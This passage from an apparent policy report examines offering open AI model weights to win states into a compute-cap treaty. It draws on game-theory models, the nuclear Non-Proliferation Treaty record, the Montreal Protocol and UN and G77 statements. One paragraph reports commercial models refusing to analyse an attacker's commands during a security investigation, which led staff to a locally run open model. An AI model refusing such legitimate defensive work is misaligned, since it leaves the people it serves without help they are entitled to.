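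Published weights offer a country some protection if the releases stop, since it keeps what it has already downloaded. Suppose a model is worth 40 in its first year and loses a third of its value each year after that. A single release would then provide about 104 over five years, while yearly replacements worth 40 each would provide 200. If the releases stopped after the first, the country would still get about half the value it had expected.

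Stafford and Trager study this problem in a formal model of two states, a leader and a laggard. In each period a state can pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Transformative AI arrives after an unknown number of discoveries and gives a lasting advantage to whichever state reaches it first. In the bargain they analyse, the laggard does no research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both return to racing.

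In some cases, offering to share technology works where offering cash would fail. If a leader pays a laggard cash to stay out of the race, its lead grows until the laggard is too far behind to compete, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. For some parameter values in the formal model, the deal holds even if one side cannot observe whether the other is complying.

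When the stakes of winning are high and ordinary advances are moderately valuable, the deal may also require a gap between the states that is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical cases, both sides keep the deal if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If the laggard is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing.

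This is discouraging for most developing states, which are too far behind to threaten to race. The leader would usually have no reason to keep sharing with them. In the model, the exception is a leader that badly fears accidents from the laggard's own research. Such a leader may share no matter how wide the gap is.

Stafford and Trager's formal model also fits a compute cap only loosely. In the model, the leader goes on to build transformative AI, whereas a cap would stop everyone from building it. The leader also shares knowledge that keeps the other side able to compete, and open weights alone may not do that. If frontier states also published their training code and data, and paid for training below the cap, recipients would keep more of their bargaining power but would also be better able to break the treaty.

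Justen suggests that the United States use institutions to make its commitments credible. It could build a record of kept promises, accept outside verification and proceed in small, reversible steps, with penalties agreed in advance. He also suggests escrow, an idea he calls speculative, in which each side deposits something valuable with a third party and loses it by breaking the deal. Frontier states could adapt this by depositing the weights of finished models trained below the compute cap with a neutral body, which would publish them on fixed dates. This would secure the release of existing models but not of future ones.

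Justen thinks all these tools could fail if advanced AI let the leading state break its agreements without losing much. A working cap reduces that danger, because it stops the leader from training much larger systems.

A provider of hosted access can cut off members as well as outsiders. GovAI warns that states may build public services on a foreign system and then be threatened with losing access unless they change their policies. Providers can also refuse particular requests. Commey recounts how the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026. Commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands, so the staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. This single incident is not a controlled comparison, but it shows why a government might want the weights even if it had good hosted access. A treaty could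 offer downloads to everyone and hosting to members.

### Could sharing make a race worse?

Sharing models could also bring a lagging state close enough to compete, and this might draw a state into a race it would otherwise have avoided. GovAI cites *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) for this concern, though the paper's own result depends on how hostile the two states are and how capable the laggard is.

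In their model, two states compete to be first to deploy a powerful technology successfully. Each can deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Losing always does a state less harm than a disaster would, but the greater the enmity between the states, the more harm losing does.

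If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, the laggard holds back, and helping it catch up makes a disaster more likely. If enmity is high and the laggard has a fair chance of winning with its current technology, it gambles on technology it does not yet understand. Catching up can then reduce the danger, because the laggard can deploy something equally capable more safely. Stafford and colleagues prove this for certain ranges of the other parameters, and they find the same pattern more widely in numerical work.

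Most developing states resemble the weak laggard, and an older model would still leave them far from the frontier. Sharing is more likely to matter for a middle power with a hostile neighbour. It would also matter less while the treaty held, because the cap would leave little of a race for states to join. If the treaty collapsed, the states that had received the most help with training would be the closest to competing.

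In this model, even sharing safety methods can raise the overall risk. If a method makes the most capable version only somewhat safer, states may deploy that version instead of choosing a weaker one or waiting.

### Who gains from release, and how quickly outsiders find substitutes

Commey compares ways of releasing a model that could do both good and harm. Commey assumes that a laboratory already has the model and that a hypothetical planner ranks the release options by their total effect on society. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, copying a hosted model's abilities or using a foreign release. Opportunistic attackers have fewer ways to get one, and there are more of them when access is easy. Defenders are the many people and organisations that protect software and other systems.

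Commey assumes that if the laboratory restricts the model, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute after a random delay. They find one at constant rates, λS for adversaries and λD for defenders, so the average wait is one divided by the rate. His baseline rates of 0.95 and 0.70 a year give average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. Restriction delays defenders more than adversaries exactly when λS is greater than λD.

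At these rates, about 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year. Immediate release would raise both figures to 100%, so defenders would gain more access than adversaries. But it would also give opportunistic attackers nearly the full capability, and nobody could undo the release. The condition on the rates is therefore not enough to determine whether release is a good idea.

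Commey compares four policies. Under controlled access, users reach the model only through the laboratory. Under a defender-first policy, the laboratory gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later. Under the other two, it publishes the weights immediately, either with model safeguards or with minimal restrictions. In the table, a welfare score closer to zero is better. The last column gives the share of 2,048 combinations of assumptions in which each policy ranks first.

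| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Ranks first in |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, public release after 1.72 years | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Safeguards help in this model because they deter some casual misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them. The shares in the last column depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access ranks first in 7.7% of cases when he narrows the ranges and in 32.3% when he widens them. Its share also rises from 2.5% in the quarter of cases with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the quarter with the most. He chose the inputs for illustration and did not estimate them from data, so the scores cannot show which policy a government should adopt.

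The model does not include a treaty, a cap on training, or states that decide whether to join. Its planner adds up benefits regardless of which governments receive them. Two parts of the model are still useful for thinking about membership.

One is the rate at which people find substitutes. Suppose members get hosted access to a new model that nobody publishes. An outsider loses the model's value only until it finds an equivalent. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 and his rate of 0.70 for defenders, that loss is 0.35 ÷ (0.70 + 0.35), or a third of the model's discounted value. The invented country was 4 short of joining, so a loss of a third of 40, or about 13, would be more than enough to make it join. If outsiders found a substitute in three months on average, the loss would fall to about 8%, or 3.2, and the country would stay out. Withholding future models therefore works as an inducement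 only while outsiders have no good alternative.

The other is the defender-first policy, which a treaty could turn into early access for members. Members would get each new model some months before the public, which would give states a reason to join even though everyone would eventually receive the weights. Commey gives a formula for the chance that the selected defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. The chance is 70% with a one-year head start and his baseline rates, under which defenders take about five months on average. If they take two years on average, it falls to 26%. Many ministries are slow to buy and install new systems, and they would gain little from a year's lead unless the treaty also paid for staff to help them. Commey leaves out the risk that a recipient leaks the weights. With dozens of governments holding copies,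 a leak would be likely, so members would have to use a hosted version of the model until its public release.

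## The nuclear record: did access to civilian technology win members, and did it spread weapons capability?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has offered civilian nuclear technology in exchange for restraint since it came into force in 1970. Access to this technology helped bring in some states that wanted reactors, most clearly after the main suppliers stopped selling to non-members, but alliances or pressure usually played a part too. Some of the help also moved countries closer to a bomb. The evidence for this is fairly strong where suppliers helped countries make weapons material, and weak where they supplied ordinary power stations.

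### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

The United States first tried to keep nuclear technology to itself. In August 1946, while the United Nations was debating international control, Congress passed an Atomic Energy Act that made the whole American programme secret. According to the Arms Control Association, the act effectively banned the release of sensitive data even on industrial uses. The Soviet Union still tested a bomb in 1949, and Britain tested one in 1952.

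President Eisenhower changed course in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and a co-author examined Atoms for Peace in 2025 as a possible model for AI. The plan offered much the same bargain as the NPT later did, but it was also a Cold War strategy to reinforce America's technological lead and contain Soviet influence.

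Eisenhower wanted an international agency to hold uranium contributed by the nuclear powers and distribute it for peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but governments never gave it enough material to become the main supplier. They preferred to deal with each other directly, which let them choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Suppliers mostly wanted to strengthen their allies or win over the enemies of their enemies, and democracies also favoured other democracies. The paper found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided their choices.

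Canada agreed in 1955 to supply India with a 40-megawatt research reactor, and the next year the United States supplied 21 tons of the heavy water the reactor needed. The Heritage Foundation's *Nuclear India and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* calls the reactor a turning point for India's weapons ambitions, because its design was ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium. India had promised to use it peacefully, but no international inspectors checked. In 1974 India exploded a device made with the reactor's plutonium and called the test peaceful.

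### Why states joined

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the NPT, but the countries that would have to forgo weapons shaped Article IV. Those with advanced industries, such as West Germany, Italy and Japan, feared that the treaty would hold back their reactor businesses. They wanted a guarantee against interference, and the article's first paragraph roughly provides one. Developing countries had little nuclear industry to protect, and Mexico pressed for a duty on richer members to help. The second paragraph contains a version of that duty. Negotiators added its reference to developing areas only weeks before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

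West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and Japan in 1970, each stating that the treaty must not hamper its peaceful nuclear work. They ratified it only in 1975 and 1976, after settling how inspections would affect their industries. But West Germany also tied its signature to NATO's continued protection, and Japan had an American security guarantee. A government already protected by another country's nuclear weapons gave up less by agreeing not to build its own. For these two countries, the demand for access to civilian technology may have influenced the treaty's terms more than it influenced the decision to join.

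Most members cannot have got power reactors from the treaty. It had 187 parties by April 2000, according to the U.S. Department of State's *NPT Article IV* (2000). *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) counted only 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes. Excluding the five nuclear-weapon states, and India and Pakistan, which never joined, leaves about two dozen, or roughly one in eight non-nuclear members. Some of the others may have hoped for reactors they never got. Many had no prospect of building a bomb, so they lost little by signing, like the poorer country in the invented example.

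The best evidence that access to civilian technology influenced decisions to join comes from states that wanted reactors but could not easily build them. In *Supply to Deny*, Gibbons (2019) uses case studies of governments deciding whether to join nonproliferation agreements. After India's nuclear test, most major suppliers made their help conditional on joining, and she concludes that this was an effective way to persuade states. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt joined the NPT partly to receive technology from Western suppliers. Case studies like these are better evidence of what officials wanted at the time than of whether a country would have joined anyway.

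Egypt's later history is less encouraging. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981, when it hoped to buy Western reactors. It did not start building a power reactor until 2022, and its supplier was Russian. It still has not accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider inspection rights. Western suppliers have little leverage to change that while Egypt can buy elsewhere.

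South Korea shows how hard it is to separate the effect of access from the effect of pressure. In the mid-1970s it wanted a Canadian power reactor, and Canada pressed it to ratify the NPT before the sale. It also wanted a French reprocessing plant, which would have separated plutonium from used fuel, and the United States pressed it to give that up. The United States had troops in the country and could threaten its security as well as its electricity supply. South Korea ratified in April 1975. Miller counts it, along with Brazil, Iran, Pakistan and Taiwan, among five countries where the United States intervened against planned exports of sensitive technology in that decade. In every case, the United States stopped the exports, at least in part, or obtained stricter safeguards.

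Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet warheads, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1994 under a deal that had to cover money and defence as well as reactor fuel. Russia agreed to supply 100 tonnes of fuel for Ukraine's power reactors, the United States promised money, and both countries and Britain gave assurances about Ukraine's security and borders. The fuel arrived, but Russia broke the assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014.

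India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the NPT, and North Korea joined in 1985 but later announced its withdrawal and tested a bomb. Even so, fewer countries built weapons than people had feared. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, few observers would have predicted that only one more state would test in the next twenty years, according to a book from the US National Academies. The NPT may be part of the reason. But Kincade argues, in a paper for the US Air Force's Institute for National Security Studies, that countries' domestic political decisions mattered at least as much as anything suppliers did. If he is right, some members that accepted civilian technology would have forgone weapons without it.

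### What members received

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme is the main international channel for the help that Article IV promises. It began in 1958 with projects of less than a year that might each provide one instrument, a training course or a fellowship. Developing countries demanded more help in the early 1970s, as the NPT greatly expanded the agency's inspection work. Adjusted for inflation, annual spending rose from $1.4 million in 1962 to over $36 million in 1985.

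In 2010 the agency spent $114 million on 890 active projects, an average of about $128,000 each. Health and medicine took 18% and farming 14%. Less than 6% went to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes finding uranium, making fuel and running reactors. Projects that year included training in cancer radiotherapy in Latin America and laboratory equipment for physics courses in Macedonia. These projects were useful, but nobody could have built a nuclear industry with this funding, because a single power reactor costs billions of dollars.

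Governments fund the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical cooperation mostly through voluntary contributions, while its inspections are funded from the regular budget, which all members must pay into. Developing countries have long complained that this makes technical assistance less dependable than inspections. The AI treaty draft published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would repeat this arrangement.

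The programme is also a poor reward for joining the NPT, because it serves members of the IAEA, and a country can belong to the agency without joining the treaty. Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, took part in 166 projects from 1973 onwards. A former inspector said that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with the agency's help.

### Suppliers' rules and the exception for India

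The NPT required inspections of exported nuclear equipment and material, but it did not clearly stop members from trading with non-members. A country outside the treaty could therefore buy a reactor, accept inspections of it, and run a second one without inspections. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, although Brazil did not join the treaty until 1998.

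India's test led suppliers to tighten their terms. The leading exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the 1970s, and in 1977 the IAEA decided to stop helping with enrichment, reprocessing and the handling of plutonium. In 1978 the United States made its nuclear exports conditional on inspection of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, including those the buyer had built itself or bought elsewhere. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992.

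These rules worked because few countries could supply the technology. Miller counts twelve countries that make fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of them belong to the group, as do all five main reactor exporters. A country that imports a light-water reactor has to keep buying fuel, so suppliers retain some influence as long as the reactor runs.

Many developing states felt cheated because they had joined a treaty that promised the fullest possible exchange of technology, and exporters were now meeting outside it to decide what was too sensitive to sell. Their complaint has some merit, since Article IV does not exclude enrichment or reprocessing. But the restrictions also made the remaining trade a reason to join, because states outside the treaty could no longer buy on similar terms.

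The exporters then made an exception for India, whose test had prompted the rules. In 2005 President Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to the suppliers' guidelines so that India could buy civilian nuclear technology. In a letter published by the Carnegie Endowment (2005), experts warned that the plan could do far-reaching harm to nonproliferation. The suppliers' group approved the exemption in September 2008. India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection and kept its promise not to test, but it did not give up its weapons or join the NPT.

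By then India had spent more than thirty years with limited access to foreign reactors and fuel, so staying out of the treaty had put it at a serious disadvantage. But other governments could see from the exemption that a large and strategically useful country might eventually get the trade without joining. Members that had given up the option of weapons in exchange for the same trade had reason to feel they had conceded too much.

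The United States has recently loosened its civil nuclear policy toward friendly countries. It has 26 civil nuclear agreements covering 50 countries (The Foreign Service Journal, 2026). Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, write that a May 2025 order calls for at least 19 more by the end of 2028. They also describe American support for a process leading to enrichment in South Korea, and signs that a pending agreement may leave that option open for Saudi Arabia. The United States still insists that Iran do no enrichment. Mintz and Sharp worry that negotiators facing a deadline will make concessions on enrichment.

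A 2017 Carnegie Endowment paper suggested that the United States offer allies packages of political, economic and military help if they chose not to develop the full fuel cycle, which Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows. These allies already belonged to the treaty, so the help would be an extra benefit for giving up something it permits. Middle powers that joined a compute cap might also demand extra benefits for giving up what the cap allows.

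### Whether civilian help spread weapons

The same knowledge and some of the same equipment can be used for nuclear power or nuclear weapons. Four statistical studies examine how often help with nuclear power led to weapons, and their findings differ largely because they count different kinds of help.

Using his data on civilian agreements, Fuhrmann (2009) found in *Spreading Temptation* that states receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that looks innocuous, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors. He concluded that all nuclear assistance carries some risk of proliferation.

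But Miller notes that more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements and never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann also adds up agreements over the years, which treats a project from 1960 as still useful in 1990. His research on suppliers also complicates his research on recipients. If suppliers favour the enemies of their enemies, they will often help countries that want a bomb because they have dangerous neighbours. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but only to the extent that they measure the danger well.

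The journal published responses the following year, together with Fuhrmann's reply, in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One respondent, Matthew Kroenig, had used a much narrower definition of risky assistance in *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009). He counted only help with designing or building weapons, large transfers of weapons-grade material, and help with enrichment or reprocessing plants. He left out scientific exchanges and reactors, which make up much of what Fuhrmann measured.

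Twelve countries received such sensitive help between 1945 and 2000. Kroenig estimated that, with other factors held constant, it raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year by 711%. The estimated increase was 338% among the 18 countries that had a weapons programme, and over 1,200% when he compared recipients only with similar countries that got no help.

These large percentages rest on China, Israel and Pakistan, the only three recipients that got the bomb in that period. For states with weapons programmes, Kroenig's standard error gives a 95% range of roughly 13% to 1,600% for the increase, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Dropping any one of the three countries did not change his findings, and the countries' histories support those findings. France, for example, built Israel a reactor for making plutonium and a reprocessing plant,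 and gave it a weapon design. But suppliers like these often wanted the recipient to succeed, so the results are weak evidence about a supplier that sincerely wants to prevent a bomb.

The IAEA's own projects are a better test of help that donors meant to be peaceful. Miller's survey of earlier research includes a 2014 study by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow of these projects and weapons programmes from 1972 to 2000. They looked separately at fuel-cycle projects, such as uranium exploration and reactor operation. A country with an average number of these (0.7) had a predicted 0.14% chance of having a weapons programme in a given year. With 4.1 projects, the chance was 0.75%, about five times as high. For a country in Iran's position in 2000, a similar increase in projects raised the predicted chance by 12 percentage points.

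Governments that already want a bomb may ask for more fuel-cycle projects, so Brown and Kaplow tried to separate cause from effect. Countries that started weapons programmes tended to have had more of these projects up to three years earlier, which suggests that the help made starting easier. That result was only weakly significant, and the period contains few new programmes. They also controlled for a country's other IAEA projects and for whether it generated nuclear power, to account for general enthusiasm for nuclear technology. The pattern did not hold for medical and industrial projects, in which countries without weapons programmes took part slightly more often.

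Miller found that from 1954 to 2000, countries with an operating power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year, against 0.25% for other countries. When he also counted reactors under construction, the order reversed, with 0.51% for countries with reactors and 0.20% for the rest. This second difference shrank once he allowed for wealth and industry. Countries with an energy programme then had about 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, which was not statistically significant. Heavy industry multiplied the odds by seven. In seven of his nine main models, the estimated effect of energy programmes was negative, though never significantly so.

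Miller admits that his tests have limited statistical power. His percentages correspond to only about 15 new weapons programmes, one of which began in a country with an operating power reactor. That country was Argentina, and historians dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb. He also excludes research reactors, so his measure would miss the kind of help that gave India its plutonium. His findings make a large effect from power stations unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

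| Study | Help counted | Main result | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | All civilian agreements | More weapons programmes and more successes | Counts agreements, including some that led to nothing |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, weapons-grade material, enrichment and reprocessing | Risk of acquiring weapons up 338% to 711% | Three successful recipients |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA fuel-cycle projects | Chance of a programme rises from 0.14% to 0.75% | States seeking weapons may ask for the projects |
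| Miller | Power reactors | No significant effect | Few cases; leaves out research reactors |

The results are reasonably consistent if the danger depends on how close the help brings a country to making weapons material. Miller adds a political explanation. A power programme gives foreign intelligence services more to watch and usually brings in inspectors, and a government that breaks its promises may lose its fuel supply. Iraq, by contrast, had no power programme and secretly got within a few years of a basic weapon before the 1991 Gulf War. American analysts missed its progress partly because they expected Iraq to need a large reactor first.

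Miller calls the old fear that nuclear power would spread weapons a partly self-defeating prophecy, because governments that held it took precautions that worked. His findings therefore apply to inspected power stations supplied by countries able to stop deliveries. A Belfer Center brief based on his article warns that the decline of America's nuclear industry weakens these restraints.

The statistical evidence on security guarantees is inconclusive. Kroenig found that states with a defence pact with a nuclear-armed state were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons, while Brown and Kaplow found that such states were more likely to have a weapons programme. Both results were weak. Brown and Kaplow also found no significant effect from ratifying the NPT, but they caution that the treaty's own effect is hard to measure because states choose whether to ratify.

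### The Montreal Protocol's fund and trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, offered a more clearly conditional bargain. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members, and later exports to them. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it followed the same limits. Developing countries with low consumption of the chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

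China and India still would not join without funding. In 1990 members agreed on a fund to help developing countries that joined cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations eventually did too.

The timing suggests that the fund mattered, though in the same years the trade ban was tightening and safer substitutes were becoming available. Donors also knew fairly well what they were paying for, because engineers could estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. Nobody can similarly estimate what a country loses by promising never to build a frontier AI industry. An AI treaty could still use the same design, with access to chips as the trade measure and a fund to help members run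 and adapt models.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear suppliers can keep some control after a sale, because inspectors can count fuel rods and seal containers, and a light-water reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two. Neither control works on published model weights, so open models would lack the restraints that Miller credits with keeping nuclear power programmes peaceful. Hosted access is closer to a fuel contract, because the provider can cut it off.

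Nuclear inspectors also have a physical standard. The isotope that sustains a chain reaction makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, 3% to 5% of the uranium in most power-reactor fuel, and around 90% of the uranium weapons designers want. These levels hardly change from decade to decade. Hatz and her co-author point out that AI has no obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material. The same model may help a hospital design a drug and someone else design a toxin, and a compute cap cannot separate the two uses.

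Even for nuclear technology, the line between civilian and military use is less clear than the enrichment percentages suggest. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and uranium enriched for a power station has already been through most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. This is why suppliers began restricting enrichment and reprocessing technologies themselves, and why those restrictions caused so much resentment.

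The nearest AI equivalent to an enrichment plant is the ability to train powerful models, including the chips, engineers and training methods. The nuclear studies would support sharing finished applications first and being more careful with training methods. But a developing country that wants independence may value those methods most.

Hatz and her co-author also doubt that the leading states could convincingly promise restraint, as the United States tried to do in 1953, because competition gives them strong reasons to develop AI quickly. They warn that relying on chip controls could deepen divisions between rival blocs and even provoke an arms race. They would target dangerous capabilities directly, through "if-then commitments" that allow development to continue unless tests reveal a capability that the parties have agreed to treat as a trigger. Under such a rule, members could keep publishing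 open models until a new one reached the trigger in testing. The tests would have to be good enough to catch the capability before release, and Hatz and her co-author consider it very difficult at present to verify that an advanced system is safe.

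## Official statements and votes: what developing states ask for

Developing states ask for AI models, but more often for the means to build and run AI themselves. In official texts from 2024 to 2026, their governments asked for computing power, money, training, data and a say in the rules. They also insisted on their freedom to develop AI, which a compute cap would limit.

### What governments have agreed to or requested

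The most widely supported text is the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution adopted without a vote in July. China proposed it, more than 140 countries sponsored it and the United States backed it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Members agreed that every state should have equal opportunities to design, develop and use AI, and they encouraged richer countries to share money, training and technology. However, the resolution is not binding, and members asked for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", so a supplier can refuse.

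The states noted the benefits and potential risks of open models, and encouraged one another to consider both before expanding the use of open-source AI. Two months later, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared commitments on digital technology. In it they counted open AI models among "digital public goods", alongside open-source software and open data.

Leaders of the BRICS countries, a group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, were more assertive in a July 2025 statement on AI governance. They declared that all countries have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". They also encouraged the development of open foundational models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt to particular tasks.

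In February 2026, 90 states, the European Union and a UN fund for farming endorsed a declaration at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The endorsers included the United States, China and twelve African countries. Ten of the endorsers were then on the UN's list of least developed countries. The endorsers recognised the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, but they only took note of a charter meant to promote this. The declaration is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times.

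The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, has been more specific. Uruguay spoke for it in New York in May 2026 and in Geneva in July. The May speech, *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), has the fuller list of requests. The group called for better access to data, computing resources, foundational models and digital public goods, on "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" terms. It also asked for technology transfer, predictable funding, support for local languages and a strong voice in setting standards. It said developing countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI.

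In Geneva the G77 asked for permanent support for universities, research centres and regulators, and for new sources of voluntary funding, but not for models. It also argued that the next divide between countries would increasingly be about the capacity to develop, govern and adapt AI, not just access to it.

African governments have made similar requests through their own institutions. The African Union's continental AI strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, includes plans to build infrastructure, data and skills. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, a far larger request than a free model could meet.

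### How well an open model would meet each demand

The table covers five of these texts: the 2024 resolution, the 2025 BRICS statement, the New Delhi declaration and the two G77 speeches. A text counts if the governments behind it asked for something, encouraged it or affirmed a right to it, but not if they only mentioned it in passing.

| Demand | Texts containing it, out of five | Would an open sub-cap model meet it? | What would still be missing |
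|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | 2 | Fully, while new releases continue | A promise of newer models |
| Computing power and other infrastructure | 5 | Not at all | Chips, electricity and connections |
| Money | 4 | Not at all | Funds, although a free model saves fees |
| Skills | 5 | Partly | Teachers, and practice in training large models |
| Data and languages | 4 | Partly | Local data and the work of adapting the model |
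| A voice in rule-making | 4 | Not at all | Votes and a seat in negotiations |
| Freedom to develop AI | 5 | Partly | Permission to train above the cap |

All five texts mention infrastructure, skills and freedom to develop AI. Of the items counted, models appear in the fewest texts. Only the G77 named computing power directly, while the other texts refer more loosely to infrastructure, AI resources or "critical components".

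The count measures how widely governments share a demand, not how much they care about it. A group can easily add an item to a list, and few members will object to a request for more money. The texts are also not independent. China proposed the resolution, belongs to BRICS and works with the G77, and the same Uruguayan delegation gave both G77 speeches. Models might also rank low because governments can already download them for free and so have little reason to ask for them at the UN.

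If companies stopped publishing models, developing states might quickly start asking for them, and a promise of continued releases in the treaty would be worth more than one would infer from the count.

An open model can help most with skills and languages. Engineers at a university can test the model, fine-tune it and learn how it fails, and a ministry can adapt it to a language that foreign companies have neglected. But they can't learn how to run a large training project from the weights alone. They would also need the training code, some of the data and people who had done it before.

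The South Centre, a research organisation that developing countries run jointly, warns in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) of dependence on foreign AI that companies have trained on those countries' own national data. Free models could add to this complaint, and a government that shares it may want payment for the data or control over its use, as well as a copy of the model.

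The demand for freedom to develop AI is the hardest to assess, because whether a treaty meets it depends on the level of the cap. A cap that binds everyone might formally satisfy the resolution's call for equal opportunities. But a government that has just asked for "policy space", or room to choose its own policies, would probably not accept Scher and colleagues' proposal that the United States and China jointly approve training runs.

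The offer also conflicts with the G77's demand for non-discriminatory access, because it works as an inducement only if states that don't join are denied the models. In May the G77 warned that measures restricting technology flows could widen the divide and "must be carefully examined". A treaty open to every state on equal terms, as the Montreal Protocol was, would be easier to defend than one whose founders chose who could join. A poor country that couldn't afford to comply would still have grounds to complain, so the treaty would need to pay for inspections.

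### The Geneva Dialogue and the demand for a voice

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where Stauffacher wants governments to negotiate risk rules and access together, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly set it up in resolution 79/325, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended.

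The chairs' conclusions were close to the G77's. According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the chairs observed in their summary an emerging agreement that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone". This directly challenges an offer of downloads alone. But the summary is the chairs' account of a discussion, and the governments did not negotiate it line by line or sign it.

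Governments are also unlikely to conclude a treaty at the Dialogue under its present mandate. Its purpose, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation, share lessons and hold open discussions on AI governance. Governments could use the next session, in New York in May 2027, to gauge interest in a bargain, but they would need a separate negotiation to settle a cap, inspections and penalties.

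Interest in AI had grown by the time leaders met in New York that September. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI at the UN that year, up from only five delegations four years earlier, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). The figure doesn't distinguish delegations that feared dangerous systems from those that wanted investment. Several safety failures at AI companies and warnings from researchers had also put AI in the news.

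At a Security Council session on AI that month, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, objected to developing countries becoming "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere". She also said they should not simply receive standards they had too little part in writing. Her first objection applies to the open models, because a country that downloads a foreign model still uses someone else's technology, even if it can modify the model. Her second applies to the treaty. If the United States and China write it and then invite others to sign, the models won't make up for leaving those countries out of the negotiation.

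The G77 said in May that an approach excluding most of the world's population would be neither sustainable nor acceptable. On this point, the treaty version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an advantage over the November draft because it gives every member a vote. Adding votes would cost the frontier states little money, but they would lose some control over the cap, and a large council might be slow to lower it if necessary.

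### China's offer at the BRICS summit

China already offers developing countries open models without asking them to limit their own training. On 13 September 2026, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, President Xi Jinping announced an "open source and inclusive AI initiative". According to Xinhua's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026), he said China would lead in establishing a BRICS open-source AI community (a "zone" in the Chinese version), support cooperation on large language models, and hold training courses. He attached no condition about compute or inspections, and he did not say which models China would contribute or for how long.

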